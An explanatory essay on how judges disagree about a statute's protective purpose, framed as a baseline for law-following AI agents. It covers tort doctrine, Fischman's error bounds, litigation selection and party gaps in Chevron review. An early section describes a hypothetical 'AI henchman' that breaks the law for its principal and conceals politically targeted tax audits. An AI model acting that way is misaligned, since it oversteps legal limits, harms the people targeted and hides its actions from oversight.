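# Judicial disagreement over statutory purpose as a human baseline for AI agents

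## Why an AI agent would need to find a statute's purpose

Statutory interpretation is deciding what a law passed by a legislature means and how it applies to particular facts. Courts do this most visibly, but lawyers, officials and ordinary people do much more of it, because they have to decide what a rule requires of them long before any judge looks at it. Often they need to know the statute's protective purpose, which is the kind of person the legislature meant to protect and the kind of harm it meant to protect them from. Judges who read the same statute carefully still disagree about its purpose. This disagreement matters in a new way now that companies and governments give work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone instead of only answering questions.

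### Agents that refuse illegal orders

An AI agent acts for a principal, the person or body whose instructions it carries out. A principal will sometimes ask for something illegal, or for something legal that is quickest to achieve by breaking the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes work, especially government work, should be designed to refuse to break the law. The term "law-following AI" means an agent that is loyal to its principal, but only within the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) specify that such an agent refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

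The alternative to a law-following agent is what O'Keefe and his co-authors call an AI henchman, which weighs the penalties for breaking the law against the benefits and breaks it whenever its principal would gain overall. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) describes hypothetical henchmen at the US tax agency that pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of the decision. A human official who did this would risk prosecution and disgrace, but no court can meaningfully punish an AI agent, so its developers have to build in the restraint.

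The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so at present an agent has no legal duties to break. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) repeats a comparison O'Keefe first drew with Ramakrishnan, that telling an AI to follow the law is a bit like telling a cow or a rock to follow it. They propose that the law give agents duties without giving them rights. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, in which developers build agents to follow the rules that would apply if the agent were human, whether or not those rules bind it. Under either approach, the agent has to work out what a statute written for people requires.

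Earlier legal scholars mostly expected programmers to translate a few rules into code before the system ran. The system wouldn't have to work out a rule's purpose later, because the programmer would already have done so. O'Keefe and his co-authors think language models have made this picture obsolete. Models can read statutes and case law in ordinary language and reason about them, so an agent can encounter a law that nobody anticipated and have to deal with whatever the legislature left unclear.

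O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that an AI agent must "perfectly obey literally every law", and the second question on their research agenda is which laws it must obey. They point out that refraining from murder and respecting the Constitution matter far more than refraining from jaywalking, and that a duty to obey every law could be too burdensome. They suggest prioritizing the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law over niche areas, but otherwise leave the list open.

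Even an AI agent bound only by "basic tort law" would have to find out what statutes are for. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. One of its basic rules incorporates thousands of minor statutes, such as traffic codes, building codes and labelling rules, but only those with the right purpose.

### The protective-purpose test

Most accident claims depend on negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. As safety legislation grew in the nineteenth century, courts had to decide how breaking a statute affected such a claim. *Judicial Discretion in Adopting Legislative Standards* (Yowell, 1997) traces the answer that most American states reached, negligence per se. Under this rule, breaking an applicable statute without a recognised excuse counts as negligence, so the jury decides whether the defendant broke the statute and whether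 the breach caused the accident, rather than whether the conduct was reasonable. Some states instead treat the breach as a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut, or merely as evidence.

Whether a statute applies can depend on its purpose. Lawyers often trace this limit to *Gorris v Scott*, an English case from 1874. A shipowner carried another man's sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm swept the sheep overboard. Their owner sued, blaming the loss on the missing pens, but the court rejected his claim. The requirement came from the *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869*, whose preamble gives its aim as keeping out and containing "contagious or infectious diseases among cattle, sheep, and other animals". Because the pens were required to stop animals infecting one another, the court would not allow a claim for sheep lost overboard, even though pens might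 have kept them on deck.

Suppose instead that the sheep had arrived alive but infected with a disease caught from animals that pens would have kept away from them. The statute, the breach and the owner are the same, but the harm is now the one the Act was passed to prevent, so the reasoning that defeated the claim no longer applies.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, states the modern American version in section 14 of its *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of the law that courts often follow but need not. A person who breaks a statute without excuse is negligent if two conditions hold:

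- the statute's design is to protect against the type of accident that the conduct caused;
- the victim belongs to the class of people whom the statute's design is to protect.

The owner of the sheep lost because the statute was not meant to prevent that type of accident. A British case from 1912 concerned the class of people a statute protects. Lord Kinnear asked of a coal-mining statute "for whose benefit it is intended", and found that it was plainly intended for the people exposed to danger in the mine.

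Section 15's excuses include cases where the person took reasonable care to comply, neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply, or would have created a greater risk of physical harm by complying than by breaching. They also include a breach that results from the confusing way the authorities presented the requirement to the public. So even the rule that treats a breach as negligence in itself makes some allowance for honest difficulty in reading the law.

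### A possible filter for an agent's duties

The same test could serve as one filter on the laws that bind an agent. Before taking a step that would break a statute, the agent would ask who might get hurt and how, and whether the statute exists to protect such people from such harm. If so, the agent would refuse. Otherwise, it would not have to treat the statute as fixed and would need another basis for deciding whether to act. This approach is attractive because it would tie refusals to injuries to real people, so the agent would not refuse over every obsolete ordinance, and because courts have applied the test for well over a century.

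An invented case shows how a statute's purpose can change what an agent should do. A statute requires every drum of industrial solvent to carry a label with the maker's name and a batch number, but gives no reason. An AI agent runs the dispatch desk at a chemicals distributor. The label printer breaks, and the manager tells the agent to send forty unlabelled drums to a waiting customer. If the legislature wanted hospitals and fire crews to be able to trace a leaking liquid, the label protects people such as the driver from being poisoned by an unidentified chemical, and the agent should refuse. If the legislature wanted tax inspectors to be able to count drums, the label protects public revenue, and a driver overcome by fumes is in the same position as the man with the drowned sheep. The filter then gives the agent no reason to refuse on the driver's account, even though the order, the statute's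 wording and the danger in the drums are the same.

Real labelling laws are often easier to interpret than this. PastPaperHero's *Osborne v. McMasters*, a student summary of an 1889 Minnesota case, describes a drugstore clerk who sold a deadly poison without the "Poison" label that state law required. The buyer drank it and died. It is clear whom the label protects without a theory of interpretation, and the court held the store liable.

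The purpose of other statutes is harder to find. A law-school exercise from Rutgers pairs *Gorris* with a law on blowing horns. The legislature may have had in mind people working in the street or, more probably, hospital patients who needed quiet. According to the exercise, "We'll probably never know for certain" what the law's actual reason was.

There are serious problems with applying the test from tort law to AI agents. Courts use it after an accident to decide who may sue, not whether anyone should have obeyed the statute. The shipowner in *Gorris* won his case even though he had broken the law. Likewise, an agent that sends out the drums because the label is "only" a tax measure has broken a statute on its manager's orders, which a law-following AI is supposed to refuse to do. The test also misses the abuses that most worry O'Keefe and his co-authors, such as unlawful surveillance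 and politically motivated audits, because Section 14 is about accidents and physical harm. At most, the test could sort the many minor regulatory statutes after some other method has identified the core prohibitions.

Tort lawyers disagree about how much a breach of statute should count. The classic argument for treating a breach as negligence is Ezra Thayer's, from 1914: a reasonable person does not break the law, and a jury that calls a breach reasonable approves of someone who put his own foresight above the legislature's. Critics reply that a legislature which sets a small fine for some conduct has not decided that the same conduct should make a driver liable for full damages. Yowell describes a Texas driver who took a red arrow, apparently the only such signal the state had ever had, to mean go. The jury thought she had behaved reasonably. An appeal court overruled the jury because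 she had broken the ordinance, and the Texas Supreme Court restored the verdict only by stretching the doctrine that excuses some breaches. Yowell would prefer to let judges decline to adopt a statute as the standard of care if it is obsolete, obscure or wildly unreasonable, even when its purpose fits the case.

Geistfeld goes further in the *Iowa Law Review* and calls the focus on statutory purpose a mistake. He thinks courts should ask whether the statute rests on a policy decision that is relevant to the tort claim. This might spare a court some guesswork about whom the legislature had in mind, but it would not help an agent much, since the agent would still have to work out which policy decision lay behind the label on the drum.

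### How judges look for a purpose

Judges divide over what evidence of purpose they may use. Textualists read a statute by the ordinary meaning of its words and give little or no weight to what the legislature hoped to achieve. Purposivists read it in light of the aim it was enacted to serve. Textualists argue that a legislature is hundreds of people with different aims who agreed only on the text, and that judges who look for a deeper aim tend to find their own. Purposivists answer that words written for familiar situations give absurd results in unfamiliar ones, and that a reader who ignores the point of a rule will misapply it.

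Even a textualist judge has to identify the statute's purpose when applying section 14, because the test explicitly depends on it, but does so using less evidence than a purposivist would. In the drum case, the textualist would look at the wording of the label rule, the definitions and the neighbouring sections. If the rule sits in a chapter on excise duty, it looks like a tax measure. A purposivist would also consider the committee reports and the events that led to the law. If those centre on a warehouse poisoning, the rule looks like a safety measure. The two judges would then reach opposite results on the driver's claim, even though both had done their work properly.

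*Gorris* doesn't show this difficulty because the 1869 Act stated its aim in a preamble, where either kind of judge would find it. Many statutes have no such preamble, and many have more than one aim. A court's wording of the test can then decide the outcome. The Texas Supreme Court has at least once asked whether protecting people like the victim was "one of the purposes" of the statute, which is much easier to satisfy than a test that looks for a single purpose.

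Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method among the design decisions required to align an AI system with law, and they present textualism and purposivism as options without choosing between them. A developer who picks one takes a side in a dispute that divides judges, but if the developer doesn't pick, the agent has to settle the question case by case.

### Which judges have the last word

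Judges who agree to ask whose benefit a statute is for can still disagree about the answer, even within one court. In *Campbell v Gordon* (2016), an injured apprentice sued the director of a company that had failed to buy the insurance a statute required. The UK Supreme Court considered Lord Kinnear's words on that question, then ruled three to two that the apprentice had no claim.

Most of the research on judicial disagreement comes from the United States, where the structure of the courts spreads such differences around the country. The president nominates federal judges and the Senate confirms them, for life, so researchers can sort their votes by the party of the appointing president. A case starts before a single judge in a district court. The losing side can appeal to one of thirteen courts of appeals, twelve of which cover regions called circuits. A panel of three judges, usually drawn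 at random from the court's members, hears the appeal, and two votes decide it. The panel's reading of a statute binds later panels and the district courts in the same circuit. The full court can rehear a case but seldom does.

It does not bind other circuits. When two courts of appeals answer the same question of federal law differently, lawyers call this a circuit split, and the statute in effect means different things in different states until the Supreme Court or Congress resolves the split. The Supreme Court hears only a few dozen cases a year, so a split can last a long time. If the label rule were federal, one circuit could read it as protecting drivers and another as protecting tax revenue, and an agent that ships drums nationwide would face both readings.

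For forty years, regulatory agencies answered many of these questions before they reached judges. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether Congress had settled the point at issue. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they would have read the statute differently.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron* and requires judges to use independent judgment about what a statute means. They may still learn from an agency's view, but they no longer have to accept it just because the statute is ambiguous. An agency now has to persuade the judge that its account of what a label was for is right, whereas a reasonable account might have been enough under *Chevron*.

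An AI agent has to act before any court proceedings begin. It could try to predict what a court would decide, as O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss, but the prediction may depend on the circuit and on which three judges are assigned. Its mistakes would also have wider effects than the judges' mistakes. A panel that misreads a statute binds one circuit, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a system in which one district judge's ruling could change the law for every law-following agent at once. They suggest giving such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of any one judge's unusual views, but the answer would still depend on a vote. Trained judges disagree about what a statute is for even with full argument from both sides and time to think, so it is unclear how much anyone can reasonably expect of an AI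 agent.

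## What disagreement can and cannot show about error

Counting how often judges disagree about statutes supports some conclusions about how reliably they read them. If two judges give opposite answers about whom a statute protects, for example, at least one of them seems to have made a mistake. But these conclusions are weaker than they look, and they depend on assumptions about law that no count can test.

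### Agreement, consistency, accuracy and calibration

Agreement is how often two readers of the same statute and facts reach the same answer. If two judges decide the same hundred cases, all like the one about the unlabelled solvent drums, and give the same answer in eighty, their agreement is 80%.

Consistency is how often one judge gives the same answer when the same question comes back. A judge who reads the label rule as a safety measure in March and as a tax measure in October is inconsistent, whatever other judges decide. A judge can also be consistent and still disagree with everyone else. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 22,000 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases got the same ruling 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, but only about 55% of the time when different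 magistrates did.

Those cases were similar but not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified. The researchers also read the hearing records for a sample of decisions that no good simple model of the magistrate could reproduce. Every decision in the sample involved a recording error, charges from outside the county or a detail missing from the court's data. Figures like the 76% therefore probably make judges look less consistent than they are.

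The accuracy of bail decisions can be checked because a released defendant either commits another offence or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, define accuracy as the proportion of correct predictions and warn that it can mislead. If fewer than 5% of the people arrested go on to reoffend, someone who always predicts that they won't is right more than 95% of the time without learning anything about any of them.

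Calibration is the match between a reader's stated confidence and how often she is right. If a lawyer is 90% sure of her reading of each of fifty statutes, she should be right about forty-five times. If she is right only thirty times, she is badly calibrated, and a client who relies on her confidence will take risks he would otherwise have avoided.

### Why nobody has an answer key

Accuracy is by far the hardest of these to measure for statutes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi focused their review on criminal risk partly because reoffending is a comparatively clear benchmark, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion is, in their words, "intrinsically difficult to measure". Only courts give official answers about what a statute means, so a researcher who wants to grade judges has to use other judges' answers.

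A reversal on appeal shows that the higher court read the statute differently and had the authority to make its reading binding. It doesn't by itself show that the lower court was wrong. In *Campbell v Gordon*, the injured apprentice lost by three votes to two. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, he would have won on the same statute and the same facts.

Calibration has the same difficulty, since nobody can check whether "90% sure" readings are right 90% of the time without knowing which readings are right. One way around this is to compare a system's confidence with how judges split, as *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) does with votes at the European Court of Human Rights. An AI system does well on this measure if it is confident where the judges were unanimous and hesitant where they divided. This skill is useful for an agent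 that has to know when to stop and ask, but the measure can't detect cases in which the whole court was wrong.

### How much two judges must disagree

Even agreement is hard to observe, because in most trial courts only one judge hears a case and nobody learns how another would have decided it. Researchers usually know only how often each judge reaches a given result. Fischman (2014), in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, works out what they can conclude from those rates alone, provided that the judges draw their cases from the same pool.

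Suppose Judge Adams and Judge Brook review decisions by a government agency. Out of any 100 cases, Adams would uphold 70 and Brook would uphold 45. Call the number that both would uphold *x*. Adams alone would uphold 70 − *x*, and Brook alone would uphold 45 − *x*, so the number of cases in which they disagree is

(70 − *x*) + (45 − *x*) = 115 − 2*x*.

The overlap *x* can't be more than 45, because Brook upholds only 45 cases. It can't be less than 15, because 70 and 45 add up to 115 and there are only 100 cases. The judges therefore disagree in at least 25 cases and at most 85. If each judge decided by tossing a coin weighted to their own rate, they would disagree in about 52.

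For any two judges with rates *p* and *q*, the rate of disagreement *D* satisfies

|*p* − *q*| ≤ *D* ≤ min(*p* + *q*, 2 − *p* − *q*).

The lower limit on disagreement is the gap between the two rates. Most studies of judges report this gap, including those that compare appointees of different presidents, so their figures are minimums. Two judges who each uphold half their cases have a gap of zero, but they might agree on every case, on none, or on any share in between.

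Fischman tests the limits on two Supreme Court justices whose votes in the same cases are public. According to a standard database, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time in the terms from 2000 to 2009, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. Those rates alone would allow them to disagree in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, which is fairly close to the minimum, but Fischman points out that nobody could have worked out that figure by intuition.

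Two judges disagree as little as their rates allow only if the judge who is more lenient overall is at least as lenient in every case. Thomas and Ginsburg nearly fit that description, since Thomas cast the more liberal vote in 4% of cases, about a tenth of their disagreements, but other judges fit it less well. BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026) describes research by Henrik Sigstad on more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant. The cases came from five settings, including the US Supreme Court and appeal courts in Norway and São Paulo. The usual ranking of strict and lenient judges failed to hold in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed. Sigstad found that these reversals largely cancel out in studies of how strict sentences affect defendants, but each one adds to a count of disagreements. The gap between two judges'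 rates can therefore greatly understate how often they disagree, especially, Fischman suggests, when the pool mixes many areas of law.

### From disagreement to error

If every case has exactly one right answer, then whenever Adams and Brook disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. They disagree in at least 25 cases out of 100, so at least 25 of the 200 decisions they would make between them are wrong, and their average error rate is at least 12.5%.

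The calculation doesn't identify who made the mistakes. Adams might be too generous to the agency in all 25 cases while Brook is always right, or Brook might be too harsh in all of them. Nor does it put the average anywhere near 12.5%. If *W* is the share of cases in which both judges are wrong, then

average error = *D*/2 + *W*.

The 12.5% figure assumes the smallest possible *D* and a *W* of zero. If the two judges disagree in 52% of cases, the minimum rises to 26%.

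The same reasoning works for larger courts. Fischman imagines seven judges who decide for the plaintiff in 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Two of them picked at random would disagree in between 21% and 50.5% of cases. Their average error rate is at least 12.9%, and it can be that low only if the law favours the plaintiff in 30% of cases, the median judge's rate.

No amount of voting data can reveal *W*, because two judges agree whether they are both right or both make the same mistake. Fischman gives the extreme example of a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so they never disagree. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, two of the three pairs disagree in every case. Anyone who measured only disagreement would think the court had become much less accurate, because average disagreement rises from zero to 67%, but the average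 error rate falls from 100% to 67%.

Judges can easily make the same mistake because they attend similar law schools, read the same briefs and follow the same precedents. If the court that set a leading precedent misread a committee report, they will all misread the statute. This tendency of several decision-makers to make the same mistake in the same case is called correlated error, and it is also a reason to be cautious when AI models agree with one another.

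Some legal theorists would object that it is impossible for nearly all the judges in a legal system to be wrong about its law. On this view, law is a matter of social fact, and a consensus among judges on a case's outcome makes that outcome correct. Fischman notes that anyone who accepts this could put a much lower ceiling on error, if the sampled judges represent the wider legal community. He also allows that most judges might get a case wrong where the law is out of date or the legal system is dysfunctional or unjust. The objection seems strongest for settled doctrine, which courts largely make themselves. It is weaker for a statute's protective purpose, at least for a purposivist who thinks the legislature had some aim before any judge looked for it.

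Agreement among judges has some value even when it isn't evidence that they are right. People can plan around a rule if they know how any judge would apply it, and it seems unfair for two people in the same position to get different results because they had different judges. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that settling a rule may matter more than settling it correctly.

Case outcomes also don't reveal some mistakes about purpose. A judge who thought that the shipowner in *Gorris v Scott* had to provide pens to keep the gangways clear would have misread the 1869 Act but still correctly rejected the claim for the drowned sheep. Fischman separates errors about the result from errors about the justification. The minimum he derives for wrong results is also a minimum for wrong reasons, but the true rate of wrong reasons could be far higher. An agent that copied the gangway reasoning would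 wrongly reject a claim for sheep that caught a disease because the ship had no pens.

### Statutes with no single right answer

The calculation changes if some statutes don't settle the question the judge must answer. Suppose half the legislators voted for the label rule to help fire crews and the other half to help tax inspectors, and nothing in the text favours either purpose. A judge who picks safety and a judge who picks revenue then disagree without either having made a mistake. Fischman calls such cases indeterminate, meaning that the law doesn't require a unique result.

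Legal philosophers disagree about how common such cases are. H. L. A. Hart thought general words have a clear core of meaning and uncertain edges, so the law binds judges in most cases but leaves them a real choice in some. Ronald Dworkin thought there was always a right answer. His ideal judge, Hercules, would find it by asking which reading best fits and justifies the law as a whole. On his view, judges who disagree are all trying to do what Hercules does, but with less ability. Rule sceptics go further than Hart and hold that legal rules seldom determine the result.

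A legal question can also have an answer that nobody can find. The law on blowing horns in the Rutgers exercise may be an example, since the legislature presumably had a reason that is now lost. Fischman's method covers both kinds of case, and the difference may not matter much to someone who has to act today.

For Adams and Brook, every case without a single right answer can absorb one disagreement that would otherwise count as an error. If *u* is the share of such cases, the average error rate is at least (*D* − *u*)/2, or zero if *u* is larger than *D*. The lowest possible average error rates are:

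| Share of cases with no single right answer | If they disagree in 25% of cases | If they disagree in 52% | If they disagree in 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 26% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 21% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 0% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 1% | 17.5% |

Dworkin would use the top row. Someone who shared Hart's view would use a lower one, but would have to study the statutes to justify the choice, because the votes are the same in every row. Sceptics who think that law is only a prediction of what courts will do, which makes judicial error impossible, must say that at least a quarter of these cases have no right answer.

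A conference draft of Fischman's article applies the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003. The judges there hear cases alone and get them more or less at random. Among those with at least fifty such cases, one granted 89% of claims and another granted 2%, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed in 28.8% to 51.7% of cases. If every claim had one right answer, the judges got at least 20% of them wrong. If a fifth of the claims had no single right answer, at least 10% of the decisions were still wrong. The judges could all have avoided error only if at least 84% of the claims had no single right answer, which is hard to accept even for someone skeptical of legal rules. But these judges also had to decide whether they believed the applicant, so an unknown part of the disagreement was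 about facts rather than the statute.

The remedy depends on whether disagreement comes from error or from indeterminacy in the law. Better training and closer review by higher courts should reduce error. If the law leaves the answer open, Fischman sees no obvious reason why a better-trained judge should be the one to choose. Likewise, a very capable AI agent could in principle make fewer errors than judges do, but it could not be more accurate than they are about the purpose of a statute that has no single purpose.

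### Which disputes reach a judge

All these figures describe cases that went to court, and most legal questions never do. A driver who stops at a red light has applied a traffic statute correctly, but nobody records it. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that go to trial aren't a random or representative sample of all disputes, and built a model to explain why.

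Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out how the model works. Each dispute sits somewhere on a line, and a fixed point on the line separates the cases the plaintiff should win from those the defendant should win. Neither side knows exactly where its own case sits, so each makes an estimate with some error and turns it into a probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial if

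*P*<sub>p</sub> − *P*<sub>d</sub> > (*C* − *S*)/*J*,

where *P*<sub>p</sub> and *P*<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that probability, *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together, *S* is what settling would cost them, and *J* is the sum at stake.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement. They will go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances are more than 20 percentage points apart. If the plaintiff thinks the case is exactly on the dividing point, she puts her chances at 50%. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to her puts them at 16%. The difference is 34 points, so they go to trial. Now move both estimates two standard deviations in the defendant's favour. The plaintiff puts her chances at about 2% and the defendant puts them at about 0.1%.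 They misjudge the case by as much as before, but they settle because both can see that the defendant would win.

Studying only cases that reach court can greatly increase measured disagreement. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions about what statutes require, 950 are easy enough that any two judges would agree. The other 50 go to court, and two judges would disagree about 20 of them. A researcher who studies court decisions would find disagreement in 40% of cases, although the judges would disagree about only 2% of the original questions. An AI agent at work would face a mix of questions much closer to the original 1,000. Appeals filter cases further, since a losing party with no real prospect of winning has little reason to pay for an appeal.

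Priest and Klein also made the bolder prediction that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard. The main reply came from models in which one side knows more than the other. If a defendant knows whether he was careless and the plaintiff doesn't, careless defendants accept her settlement offer and careful ones go to trial, so she loses more often than she would if every case were tried. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that in a model of this kind plaintiffs could win any share of trials. Most empirical studies have also found win rates other than 50%. Selection is also weaker than Priest and Klein thought. They assumed that about 99% of US cases settle, but a better estimate is around two-thirds, because judges dispose of many cases on motions without a trial.

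Klerman and Lee conclude that the more basic claim still holds, because litigated cases differ from settled ones in nearly every model and in most of the evidence. In the best test they know of, experts reviewed medical malpractice files. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. One study of New York injury cases, however, found almost no difference between litigated and settled cases.

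The reply weakens the inference that litigated cases are difficult. If careful defendants go to trial because the plaintiff can't see how careful they were, a judge who hears the evidence may find the case easy. Disputes about a statute's purpose probably fit the original model better, since both sides can read the same statute and committee reports. Court cases very likely overstate how much judges would disagree about law in general, but nobody knows by how much.

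Using only published opinions adds a further selection effect. US courts of appeals leave many decisions unpublished, typically the routine ones, so the published cases contain an even larger share of hard questions. Publication can also bias comparisons between judges, which depend, as Fischman warns, on cases entering the sample for reasons unrelated to who decided them. Suppose two judges vote identically, each upholding the agency in 70 cases out of 100. One publishes every opinion. The other publishes all 30 opinions that go against the agency but only 30 of the 70 that uphold it. In the published opinions, the judges uphold the agency at rates of 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 percentage points that comes entirely from their publication choices.

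## Votes by party of appointment when courts review agencies

Researchers have compared judges most often in cases where someone challenges a federal agency's reading of a statute. These cases are easy to count because each judge either accepts the agency's reading or rejects it, and anyone can look up which president appointed the judge. The party gap is the percentage-point difference between how often judges or panels of opposite political leaning reach a given result in comparable cases.

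From 1984 to 2024, these cases also tested whether a legal rule could keep judges' politics from affecting how they read statutes. A judge who followed *Chevron* faithfully would often have upheld readings she disliked. If every judge had followed it faithfully, Republican and Democratic appointees would have upheld much the same readings.

### Early studies of one court

The first studies looked at the D.C. Circuit, the federal court of appeals in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations. *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (Revesz 1997) found that ideology significantly influenced judges' votes in the court's environmental cases. A judge's vote depended even more on the party of the other two judges on the panel than on the judge's own party.

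Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller's *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998) studied about 170 of the same court's decisions from 1991 to 1995 that cited *Chevron*. *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (Barnett, Boyd and Walker, 2018) summarises its results. Panels were 31% more likely to defer to the agency when its policy matched their presumed preferences. When deferring meant accepting a policy that most of the panel presumably disliked, panels with three judges from the same party deferred 33% of the time, compared with 62% for panels with one judge from the other party.

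They explained the difference by calling the judge whose party of appointment differs from the other two's a "whistleblower". If the other two ignore *Chevron* to get the result they want, she can expose them in a dissent, and that threat may be enough to make them follow the rule. The evidence for this was thin, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level, which means that a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if whistleblowers had no effect.

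The party gap also seemed to depend on the kind of case. Orin Kerr studied published appeals from 1995 and 1996 that applied *Chevron*. Republican appointees upheld every denial of government benefits, while Democratic appointees upheld 40%. In immigration cases, Republican appointees sided with the government 71% of the time and Democratic appointees 42%. But in economic regulation cases, Democratic appointees upheld the agency 92% of the time and Republican appointees 68%.

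### Sorting the cases by who sued

*Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?* (Miles and Sunstein, 2006) extended the comparison to the Supreme Court and all the courts of appeals. It covers 69 Supreme Court decisions from 1989 to 2005 that applied *Chevron*, and 253 published appeals court decisions from 1990 to 2004, containing 758 votes, on how two agencies interpreted statutes. The agencies were the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions. Miles and Sunstein chose them because their decisions are politically contentious, so the gaps between the two parties' appointees are probably larger than they would be for an average statute.

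They classified an agency's reading by who had challenged it, counting it as liberal if a company or industry group sued and as conservative if a union or public interest group sued. Suppose a federal agency had issued the label rule for solvent drums. Its reading would count as liberal if solvent makers sued to get rid of the rule, and as conservative if a firefighters' union sued because the agency had exempted small drums.

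Miles and Sunstein admit that this method is crude, but it leaves a researcher little room to classify cases to suit a theory. They departed from it only to correct a few obvious errors, such as challenges by Focus on the Family, a public interest group that is clearly not liberal. They dropped a third agency, the Federal Communications Commission, because its cases had too many parties and issues to classify.

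For the Supreme Court, the study grouped justices by reputation rather than by appointing president. This was sensible because Republican presidents had appointed two of the four justices in the liberal group. The three most conservative justices upheld 76% of agencies' conservative readings and 46% of their liberal ones, a 30-point gap. The four liberal justices upheld 85% of liberal readings and 58% of conservative ones, a 27-point gap. Justices' stated views of *Chevron* were a poor guide to their votes. Antonin Scalia, its strongest supporter on the Court, upheld agencies least often, at 52%, while Stephen Breyer, the strongest critic of a broad reading of it, upheld them most often, at 82%.

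For the courts of appeals, Miles and Sunstein classified judges by the party of the appointing president. They analysed the 680 votes in cases where the court applied *Chevron*. Democratic appointees voted to uphold 74% of liberal agency readings and Republican appointees 60%, a gap of 14 points. Democratic appointees voted to uphold 51% of conservative readings and Republican appointees 70%, a gap of 19 points in the other direction.

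Miles and Sunstein found that Democratic appointees upheld agencies in 64.0% of all these votes and Republican appointees in 63.7%. When they counted votes for the liberal side instead of votes for the agency, the gap was 17 points. The two groups sided with agencies at nearly the same rate but in different cases, which is a real example of Fischman's warning that judges with equal rates can still disagree often.

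They considered a less political explanation, which is that textualists may find more often that a statute's words settle the question and so have less reason to defer. Because textualist judges tend to be conservative, this could help explain why the conservative justices upheld agencies 57% of the time, against 75% for the liberal justices. But a textualist should be equally strict with liberal and conservative readings, so textualism alone doesn't explain why the same three justices upheld agencies at a rate 30 points higher when the challenger was a union or an environmental group instead of a company.

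Barnett and colleagues later tested Scalia's version of this explanation, that judges like him would find fewer statutes ambiguous. In more than 1,100 applications of *Chevron*, conservative panels were no more likely than liberal panels to call a statute clear.

### How colleagues change a judge's vote

The differences were much larger when all three judges on a panel came from the same party. Miles and Sunstein found these rates in the courts of appeals:

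| Judge | Upheld liberal readings | Upheld conservative readings | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic appointee with two others | 85.7% | 54.2% | 31.5 |
| Democratic appointee on a mixed panel | 70.1% | 50.5% | 19.7 |
| Republican appointee on a mixed panel | 64.7% | 59.1% | 5.7 |
| Republican appointee with two others | 50.6% | 100% | 49.4 |

Republican appointees on mixed panels voted for liberal readings slightly more often than for conservative ones. On all-Republican panels they favored conservative readings, by over 40 percentage points according to Miles and Sunstein.

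These panel effects have several possible explanations besides whistleblowing. People who already agree tend to become more extreme when they discuss something together, and Sunstein has argued elsewhere that this happens to judges too. A judge who is outnumbered may also go along with her colleagues because a dissent takes work and wouldn't change the outcome. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show what judges on mixed panels privately thought, because appeals judges seldom dissent. A Democratic and a Republican appointee who hear a case together will usually cast the same vote even if they disagree.

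The figures for one-party panels come from very few cases. The 39 votes behind the 100% figure came from only 13 panels, and the 24 votes of all-Democratic panels on conservative readings came from eight panels. Miles and Sunstein warn against putting too much weight on the exact sizes of these differences. One-party panels are also a minority. They would make up about a quarter of panels on a court divided evenly between the parties, and they made up 26% in the later data of Barnett and colleagues.

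### Whether deference narrows the gap

A 17-point gap in cases that applied *Chevron* shows that the rule didn't remove politics from judges' votes, but the gap might have been larger without the rule. Miles and Sunstein had little evidence on this because their Supreme Court data included only 15 cases in which the Court did not apply *Chevron*. The liberal and conservative justices were about as divided in those cases as in the others.

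Barnett and colleagues studied a much larger set of 1,613 readings from many agencies, 29% of them in immigration cases. The set covers every published decision of the courts of appeals from 2003 to 2013 that considered applying *Chevron* or *Skidmore*, an older and weaker rule under which judges give an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves. Courts accepted about 77% of readings when they used *Chevron* and fewer than 55% when they did not.

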